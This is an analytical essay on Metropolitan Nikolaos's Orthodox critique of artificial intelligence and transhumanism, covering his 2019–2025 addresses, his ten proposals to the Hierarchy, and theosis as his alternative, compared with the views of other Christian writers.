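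The distinction from 2019 holds up best. A program might prove every theorem mathematicians care about and experience nothing, so original discoveries are not evidence that AI is conscious. But they do mean that Nikolaos cannot treat a lack of originality as a sign that it isn't. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and he concedes in the 2024 article that "we do not know how they think". He may well be right that chatbots are not conscious, but his confidence comes from his belief about where human minds come from, not from anything he has observed in machines.

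### A machine that builds its own replacement

Nikolaos sees behind these projects a view of human beings that he calls a new anthropology. In 2019 he argued that if a human being is a biological machine with a definitive end, then death is a return to non-existence and a lifetime is barely visible in the ocean of cosmic time. The only ability people have left, in his account, is to construct the "man" who will surpass them in power and intelligence and eventually destroy them.

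That conclusion does not follow. People who expect nothing after death still raise children, nurse the sick and write music. The ancient Epicureans believed death was final and prized friendship above almost everything else. The view also describes transhumanists poorly, since they are less willing than most people to accept a definitive end.

Nikolaos himself calls man "a complex intelligent biological machine" two pages earlier in the article, where he explains why people can build digital likenesses of themselves. He can hold both views only if he thinks a human being is a machine in some respects and more than a machine in others. He put this more carefully in the Athens talk, where he complained about reducing people to a one-dimensional biological existence or to a machine that only thinks.

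His argument is stronger as a warning about attitudes. Someone who thinks of people as equipment for processing information has little reason to object when better equipment arrives. The roboticist Hans Moravec came close to this attitude in *Mind Children* (1988), where he welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. Nikolaos said in Athens that people no longer try to improve what they are and want to become what they build, which is a fair criticism of Moravec. But Bostrom, who also thinks a computer could run a mind, has spent much of his career warning about human extinction.

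In 2019 Nikolaos gave the bishops another reason to fear replacement, one that does not depend on any belief about death. He said that if machines do everything the economy needs better than people can, the political and economic system may lose its incentive to invest in people. This is probably his most practical argument about replacement, but he had weakened it by telling the same audience a little earlier that AI was no threat to existing jobs.

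### The October 2025 address

The heading of the last part of the 2024 article includes the phrase "new anthropology", followed by a question mark. This became the subject of Nikolaos's address to the Hierarchy on 8 October 2025, the day of the Athens talk, titled "Artificial Intelligence: The Church before the Emerging New Anthropology". *ΙΕΡΑΡΧΙΑ 2025* (Stroumpakos, 2025) reproduces the Synod's communiqué, with extracts from the address and its ten proposals.

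Nikolaos told the bishops that AI was perhaps the greatest challenge in the Church's history, greater even than persecutions and heresies. He said that persecutors and heretics did not deny God, whereas people who deify technology replace the human mind with mechanical logic and lose sight of God altogether. His claim about persecutors is historically doubtful, since the Soviet state taught atheism and killed very large numbers of Orthodox clergy.

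He also feared that people may no longer understand what the Church means by a human being made in God's image. *The 10 Proposals for Artificial Intelligence* (Nikolaos, 2025), an English version of the news, paraphrases this as man becoming incomprehensible to himself. In the communiqué he makes the narrower claim that the Church's listeners may not understand its preaching.

Four of the ten proposals bear on human nature:

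- The first is to understand what AI is, and how and how far it affects human beings.
- The fourth is for the Church to make an algorithm of its own and "catechise" it, so that it does only good.
- The sixth is to protect the mystery of worship and keep it separate from emotional illusions.
- The tenth is to accept that the Church does not exist to overturn developments, however bad they may be, but to bear witness to its faith.

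The other six proposals are mostly about how the Church should behave. Nikolaos wants it to avoid conspiracy theories, to use technology in its pastoral and social work, and to explain its theology in contemporary language. He also asks it to rely on prayer, to live by grace instead of talking about miracles, and to trust that it has God's answers to evil. To Vima reported that he wanted the Church to use AI to present its theology, but the proposal on theology does not mention AI.

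The proposal to catechise an algorithm is the most surprising, because catechism prepares people for a life of faith, and Nikolaos says machines cannot repent, love or search for God. In the Athens talk he said he would teach the machine "mechanical humility", the expression of love and an inability to do evil. This is a programme for safe behaviour, similar to what AI companies attempt when they train their models to refuse harmful requests.

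This position is consistent with his view of freedom, because a being that cannot do wrong has no self-determination. Nikolaos wants to protect self-determination in people and does not expect to find it in machines. The position is harder to reconcile with his warning, in the same talk, that nobody can restrain a tool that has learned to overcome every restraint.

Nikolaos's tenth proposal also differs from the position of Fr Georgios Lekkas, who wanted criminal penalties for combining human capacities with machines. Nikolaos did not ask the bishops for any bans. According to the communiqué, they commended his address. The English version is stronger, stating that they approved it unanimously.

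He ended by saying that the renewed human being is incomparably superior to anything the new anthropology can produce, but that the Church will persuade people of this only if its members live by the Gospel. Otherwise, he warned, AI will dominate both the world and the Church, and AI's god will seem more real than the Church's.

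## Theosis as his alternative to transhumanism

Nikolaos ranks the renewed human being, a person in union with God, above anything technology can produce. He describes this union, called theosis, most fully in the lecture that Bigorski Monastery published, where he gives it far more space than transhumanism. He calls it an extraordinary potential hidden in every human being, and he quotes the Greek playwright Menander on how glorious man is when he becomes truly human. He thinks people who try to become super-beings will lose what makes them human.

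### A gift in four stages

In the Bigorski Monastery text, Nikolaos says that theosis is "not a state to be attained but a gift from God". God gives it to people with a pure and humble heart, and nobody can earn it by tireless effort or by keeping strict rules. Those who receive it share in the divine energies, a term Nikolaos does not explain. In general Orthodox teaching, the energies are God's activity as distinct from his essence, and people can share only in the energies. Țăran (2026), in *Technological Eschaton Versus Cosmic Transfiguration*, explains that Gregory Palamas, a fourteenth-century monk and archbishop, defended this distinction because it makes the union real without confusing God with his creatures.

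Nikolaos divides the way to this union into four stages. In the first, faith, a person learns to recognise God's presence continually. Faith in this sense starts with a longing for God, and is different from accepting an argument for his existence or adopting a religion out of fear or social pressure. In the second, purification, the person draws near to God and tries to become like him. The third is illumination, in which the person communicates with God through prayer. The fourth is theosis, when God pours his energies on the soul and gives it love, joy and wisdom beyond what people can naturally reach.

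Orthodox writers more often describe three stages. In *Godmanhood vs Mangodhood*, the theologian Brandon Gallaher begins with purification, in which people fight their passions, the disordered desires that enslave them. Nikolaos puts faith first, which made sense for a mixed audience in Seoul.

Theosis has stages that require effort, which may seem odd if it is a gift. Gallaher quotes the abbot John Climacus, who recommended standing all night, short rations of bread and patience under insults, and Nikolaos later tells his listeners to strive to make the most of their potential. The usual Orthodox answer is that effort prepares a person to receive grace but does not produce it, as a farmer can plough a field but cannot make it rain. This answer is coherent, but it means that theosis also involves a demanding programme of self-improvement. Theosis differs from transhumanism in the belief that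 this programme cannot succeed without grace.

### The saints he offers as evidence

In the third part of the Bigorski Monastery lecture, Nikolaos says that a deified person may know a stranger's name and past, foresee events or cure an incurable illness. He says such people act gently and never to satisfy anyone's curiosity.

The first is St Seraphim of Sarov, a Russian monk who died in 1833. A visitor named Motovilov asked him how anyone could be certain of being in the Spirit of God. Seraphim took him by the shoulders, and Motovilov saw the monk's face become brighter than the sun. They were sitting in a forest with snow falling on them, yet Motovilov felt warm and filled with a peace and joy he could not describe. Seraphim told him that he too was now shining, or he could not have seen the light.

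Gallaher retells the same story and identifies the light with the uncreated light that the disciples saw at Christ's Transfiguration. For Orthodox readers, this makes the story an example of the divine energies reaching the body. It is weak evidence, because it rests on one devoted witness and first appeared in print in 1903, some seventy years after the conversation.

In the last part of the Bigorski Monastery lecture, Nikolaos gives a second example, a Serbian saint whom the Nazis imprisoned at Dachau. Nikolaos quotes a prayer in which the saint asks God to bless his enemies and even to multiply them. The saint writes that friends had bound him to the earth, while enemies drove him into God's embrace. They scourged him when he hesitated to discipline himself and laughed at him when he posed as mighty. The saint concludes that his only real enemies are inside him. Nikolaos presents the prayer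 as testimony of how a deified person regards his tormentors.

He does not name the saint, but the prayer comes from *Prayers by the Lake* by Bishop Nikolai Velimirović, published in 1922. The Germans sent Velimirović to Dachau in 1944, so the prayer shows what he believed about enemies two decades earlier, not how he treated his guards. His record is also disputed. A book published under his name after his death, supposedly written at Dachau, attacks Jews in ugly terms, although some of his admirers doubt he wrote it.

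The prayer is still the better example for Nikolaos's purpose. A transhumanist could imagine a device that makes faces shine or keeps people warm in the snow, but no list of enhancements includes gratitude for one's enemies. (A critic might add that victims should not have to thank their abusers, and the prayer does come close to asking for more abuse.)

### Grace and technique

Transhumanism and theosis differ most basically in where the change comes from. A well-engineered drug or implant works on kind and cruel people alike, but theosis depends on God's free decision and on the humility of the person who receives it. Nikolaos says that a person's greatness lies in what God manifests through them, so a saint who heals someone has no achievement to boast of.

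Christians do not normally treat grace and technique as rivals, since they thank God for a successful operation and also credit the surgeon. Nikolaos accepts this in medicine, so he needs a reason why God could not also deify people through technology. His reason is that theosis is a relationship, which technology can support but not create, just as a telephone lets friends talk but does not make them friends. A treatment that cleared a patient's mind might therefore make prayer easier, and he would have little ground for objecting to it.

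### Sin, death and natural limits

According to Bigorski Monastery, Nikolaos names the ego and death as the two greatest human enemies in the second part of the lecture, and later adds time. He says the ego produces the passions, death produces fear, and time makes people short-sighted about life. In a 2024 article, Chatzinikolaou writes that people do not need to transcend their natural traits, because "we need to transcend our sinfulness".

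Death does not fit this neatly, because it is not a sin and most people see it as the most obvious natural limit. But general Orthodox teaching does not treat death as natural. Țăran, following St John of Damascus, describes it as a rupture between soul and body that goes against human nature, so overcoming it restores that nature. On this view, a transhumanist is right to want to defeat death. Nikolaos can object to the means, or to the hope of succeeding without God, but he cannot object that the transhumanist is refusing to accept human nature.

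He ends the lecture with an image of people trapped inside a sphere of logic, everyday life and their own faculties. He says transhumanism might enlarge the sphere but its problems would remain, whereas theosis makes the surface transparent, so that people can know and experience God. He adds that nobody feels confined for lack of intelligence or power.

His own examples suggest otherwise, since a more intelligent physicist might make progress on dark matter, dark energy or the question of why space has the dimensions it does. He also compares a humble person to an atom, which is tiny but holds great energy, and to a star whose gravity becomes very powerful when it collapses. These comparisons are illustrations, and nothing about humility follows from physics. The image of the sphere works better for guilt or loneliness, which a larger memory would not relieve.

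### Human nature and the body

Nikolaos insists that the deified person stays human. He says such a person becomes "in a sense, a relative god" but keeps their personality, and he dislikes the word "transcendence" when it implies abolishing human nature. Gallaher gives the standard Orthodox formula that people become gods by grace and never by nature.

Yet the deified saints in Nikolaos's lecture read hearts and already live eternity in the present. Harari, whom Gallaher quotes at length, includes reading minds and escaping death among the abilities that would make technologically enhanced humans godlike. If an implant that revealed other people's thoughts would make its owner post-human, it is not obvious why the saint remains human.

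His best answer is that the saint's power still belongs to God, who acts through the saint, whereas the implant's power belongs to its owner. But people also own telescopes and aeroplanes, which give them powers no human body has, and they remain human. His answer explains why saints do not become a new species, but it does not show that users of technology become one. That would follow only if the technology altered something essential, and he does not say in the lecture what that would be.

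He says even less about the body. He states that Christ deified human nature through his Resurrection and Ascension and offers the same potential to everyone, and Motovilov's warmth in the snow implies that the body takes part. Other Orthodox writers give a fuller account. Țăran, a Romanian doctoral student, points out that the risen Christ still had the marks of the nails and ate fish with his disciples, although he could pass through locked doors. Christians therefore expect God to raise and transform the same body that died. Țăran adds that believers begin this transformation when they receive the Eucharist.

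He contrasts this with mind uploading, and raises the familiar objection that an upload is only a copy. But many bodies have burned or become part of other living things, so a sceptic can ask why the person God resurrects is not also a copy. Christians usually reply that the soul survives death and provides the continuity. A transhumanist who believed in souls might then ask why a soul could not accompany an upload, and the Christian would have to reply that God decides where souls go.

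Țăran is more useful than Nikolaos on practical cases. He asks whether an intervention serves the embodied person or treats the body as a platform to be replaced. A neural implant that restores a paralysed patient's speech passes this test, as does a gene therapy that corrects a lethal mutation. Nikolaos includes genetic correction in his list of self-deifying techniques, so Țăran disagrees with him here, apparently with good reason.

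### Self-deification and the new idol

In the 2019 address, Nikolaos uses "self-deification" for the attempt to gain godlike powers without God. He argues that science makes people feel they know everything and technology makes them feel they can do anything, so they want to correct their Creator and make their own paradise, world and man. He cites the physicists' "theory of everything" as an example of the first feeling. The example is a poor one, because the name refers to a single account of nature's basic forces, which physicists do not yet have and which would not answer medical questions, for instance.

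Nikolaos relies on a phrase from Genesis 3:5, where the serpent promises Adam and Eve that they will be "as gods" if they eat the forbidden fruit. He contrasts this with Genesis 1:26, in which God makes human beings in his image and likeness. He says people should grow to resemble God, but they try to replace him.

Since theosis also makes people godlike, Nikolaos has to explain what was wrong with the serpent's offer. Gallaher supplies an answer from early Christian writers. Ephrem the Syrian, for example, compared the forbidden knowledge to a fruit that is sweet in season and bitter to anyone who picks it early. God meant to give it to Adam and Eve later, when they had grown through obedience. On this reading, it is good to want to be like God, but sinful to try to seize that likeness before God gives it. This answer fits Nikolaos's argument well, though he does not use it.

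He then claims that worshipping a self-made human likeness is worse than older idolatry. In the 2024 article, Chatzinikolaou argues that the ancient idolater made a material representation of a god who was alien and unknown to him, but whom he at least believed to exist. The new idol is a god people know they constructed. It is "in our image", and they admire it mainly because they made it, so they are really worshipping themselves.

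Nikolaos is right that most ancient pagans thought of a statue as standing for a god. This view is fairer to them than the Bible often is. Isaiah mocks a carpenter who cooks his dinner over half a log and bows down to the other half, as if idolaters had always worshipped their own handiwork. Nikolaos's claim that people now worship their machines is weaker. The engineer Anthony Levandowski did found a church devoted to a future AI god, but most people who admire a computer program have no wish to pray to it. Pride in one's own work is a more common fault, and explaining it does not require a new theory of idolatry.

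Nikolaos writes that technology is "not a bad thing, nor is AI", and that AI could prove beneficial. He sees danger in the possible folly of its designer. The English version calls this folly "intellectual", but the Greek adjective is *pnevmatiki*, which from a bishop more naturally means "spiritual". A brilliant engineer could have this defect. Two people might therefore build the same device, one as an act of service and the other as an act of self-worship, and nobody could tell their motives by examining the device.

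### "Let us become what we were"

In the 2024 article, Nikolaos answers the idea of the self-deified man with a line from a sermon by St Gregory the Theologian, a fourth-century bishop, for the feast of Christ's baptism. Gregory urges his listeners not to remain what they are but to become what they were. Nikolaos takes "what they were" to mean the human being of the first chapter of Genesis, who reflects God and moves towards his likeness. He accepts that people should change, but he wants them to recover this earlier condition, whereas transhumanists want them to become something new.

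Taken literally, the line assumes that human beings were once better than they are now. Evolutionary biology does not support this, since disease and death are far older than our species. Nikolaos would do better to read Genesis as an account of what people are for. This reading has early support. Gallaher reports that Irenaeus of Lyons, in the second century, distinguished the image of God, which everyone has, from the likeness, which people acquire as God transforms them. On this reading, Adam had a calling he had not yet fulfilled, and becoming what we were means taking it up again.

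Nikolaos also cites John 14:12, where Jesus promises that whoever believes in him will do the works he does, and greater ones. He takes the verse as proof of human value and potential, and says the works that matter are those that lead to a sanctified, Christ-like person. The verse helps him less than he supposes, because Jesus healed the blind and raised the dead, and a Christian who favours ambitious medicine could quote it just as confidently.

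### If God does not exist

Nikolaos says the whole debate depends on whether God exists. If there is no God, he tells listeners in the second part of the Bigorski Monastery lecture, theosis is irrelevant, and transhumanism may be the final proof of human loneliness and despair, an endless imitation of something that does not exist. If God exists and people can commune with him, nothing is better than union with God and nothing is "more pointless than transhumanism".

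Neither half of this argument quite follows. An atheist who wants to avoid dementia is not imitating God and need not be in despair. If God exists, a longer or healthier life may still have a point. Methuselah lives for 969 years in Genesis, which does not present his long life as pointless. Nikolaos's conclusion holds only against someone who expects enhancement to do what union with God would do.

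He also calls the experience of theosis irrefutable evidence of God's existence. The experience may convince the person who has it, but everyone else has to rely on reports. Sufi and Hindu mystics also report union with the divine, and their religions contradict Orthodox teaching.

An unbeliever can still accept much of what Nikolaos says about the ego. Stoics and Buddhists also taught that people suffer from their own cravings and that more power does not cure them. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), the philosopher Michael Sandel objected to enhancement because it weakens people's sense that their talents are a gift. He thought that people without religious belief could share this objection, though critics reply that a gift needs a giver. But an unbeliever cannot accept Nikolaos's remedy for death. For such a reader, theosis is not an alternative to transhumanism, and the choice is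 between accepting death and trying to postpone it.

Nikolaos also says that transhumanism and theosis are "ultimately incomparable" and that their aims are not opposed, although his lecture compares them throughout. He probably means that they differ in kind, so that no amount of enhancement could bring about union with God. On that reading, he can still compare their value without contradicting himself. But if their aims are not opposed, a person could pursue both. A monk, for example, might take a drug that slowed ageing and spend the extra decades in prayer. The two conflict only when someone makes enhancement the purpose of life.

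### Among other Christians

Gallaher is much harsher. He opens his paper with the sentence "Transhumanism is Satanic" and says he means it literally. He takes his framework from Russian religious thinkers, who contrasted Godmanhood, in which God becomes human and raises people to share his life, with Mangodhood, in which people make themselves gods. He gave the paper at the *Theologia* conference in October 2023, according to the programme in the Church of Greece's *A Brave New “Digital” World* (2024). The Greek version is Gallaher (2024).

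Sergii Bulgakov, one of Gallaher's sources, described human self-assertion without God as "atheism or even anti-theism". Nikolaos used a very similar phrase in 2019 and 2024, "arrogant atheism – or rather anti-theism and self-deification". He does not cite Bulgakov, and the phrases may be similar only because this language is common among Orthodox writers. Bulgakov was more cautious than Gallaher in one respect, since he thought pure self-deification was not immediately accessible to human beings.

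Gallaher has read the transhumanists he attacks, including Max More and Ray Kurzweil, so he can show that some of them talk about becoming gods or escaping biology. He overgeneralises when he attributes a disdain for the body to the whole movement. Țăran is more careful, noting that some transhumanists value the body and want to improve it. Nikolaos has read less transhumanist writing than either but reaches a milder verdict, perhaps because his experience of medicine makes it hard for him to see laboratory research as demonic.

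Other Christians want to keep the word "transhumanism". A 2022 lecture by the Orthodox scholar Jean-Claude Larchet presented divinization as the model of "true transhumanism", according to Holy Trinity Seminary's announcement, *Tuesday May 3, 5PM Lecture by Dr. Jean-Claude Larchet* (2022). The American theologian Ron Cole-Turner traces the idea of transhumanism to Dante, according to *The Pilgrim’s Progress or Regress?* (2024). Dante invented the verb *trasumanar*, "to pass beyond the human", for the change that awaits people on their way to glory.

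Cole-Turner agrees with Nikolaos that secular transhumanism is self-centred and that theosis requires people to empty themselves of self-will. But he thinks people can properly use technology to take part in God's transformation of the world, as long as they credit the work to God. This seems to meet Nikolaos's objection about motive. *The Pilgrim's Progress or Regress?* answers that the two kinds of progress are incompatible, because theosis is endless growth in the love of God and transhumanism is an endless desire for power and control. The desire for power describes some transhumanists well, but the argument assumes that nobody could want the technology out of love, which Cole-Turner denies.

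The charge of "arrogant atheism" is hardest to apply to religious transhumanists. Gallaher says most transhumanists deny any god beyond themselves, so the charge of atheism fits them. It does not fit the devout Fedorov, who believed that humanity's common task was to raise the dead by its own labour. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, teaches that technology is among the means God has provided for people to become like him. The Christian Transhumanist Association holds that Christ calls people to work against illness, hunger and death.

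Nikolaos could still call these believers arrogant, on the ground that they want God's gifts on their own schedule. But he would have to show this from what they say and do, and they describe themselves as God's helpers. His earlier objection, from the lecture, applies to them better because it does not depend on their motives. Even if Fedorov's descendants raised the dead, those people would still have to learn to pray and to forgive their enemies.
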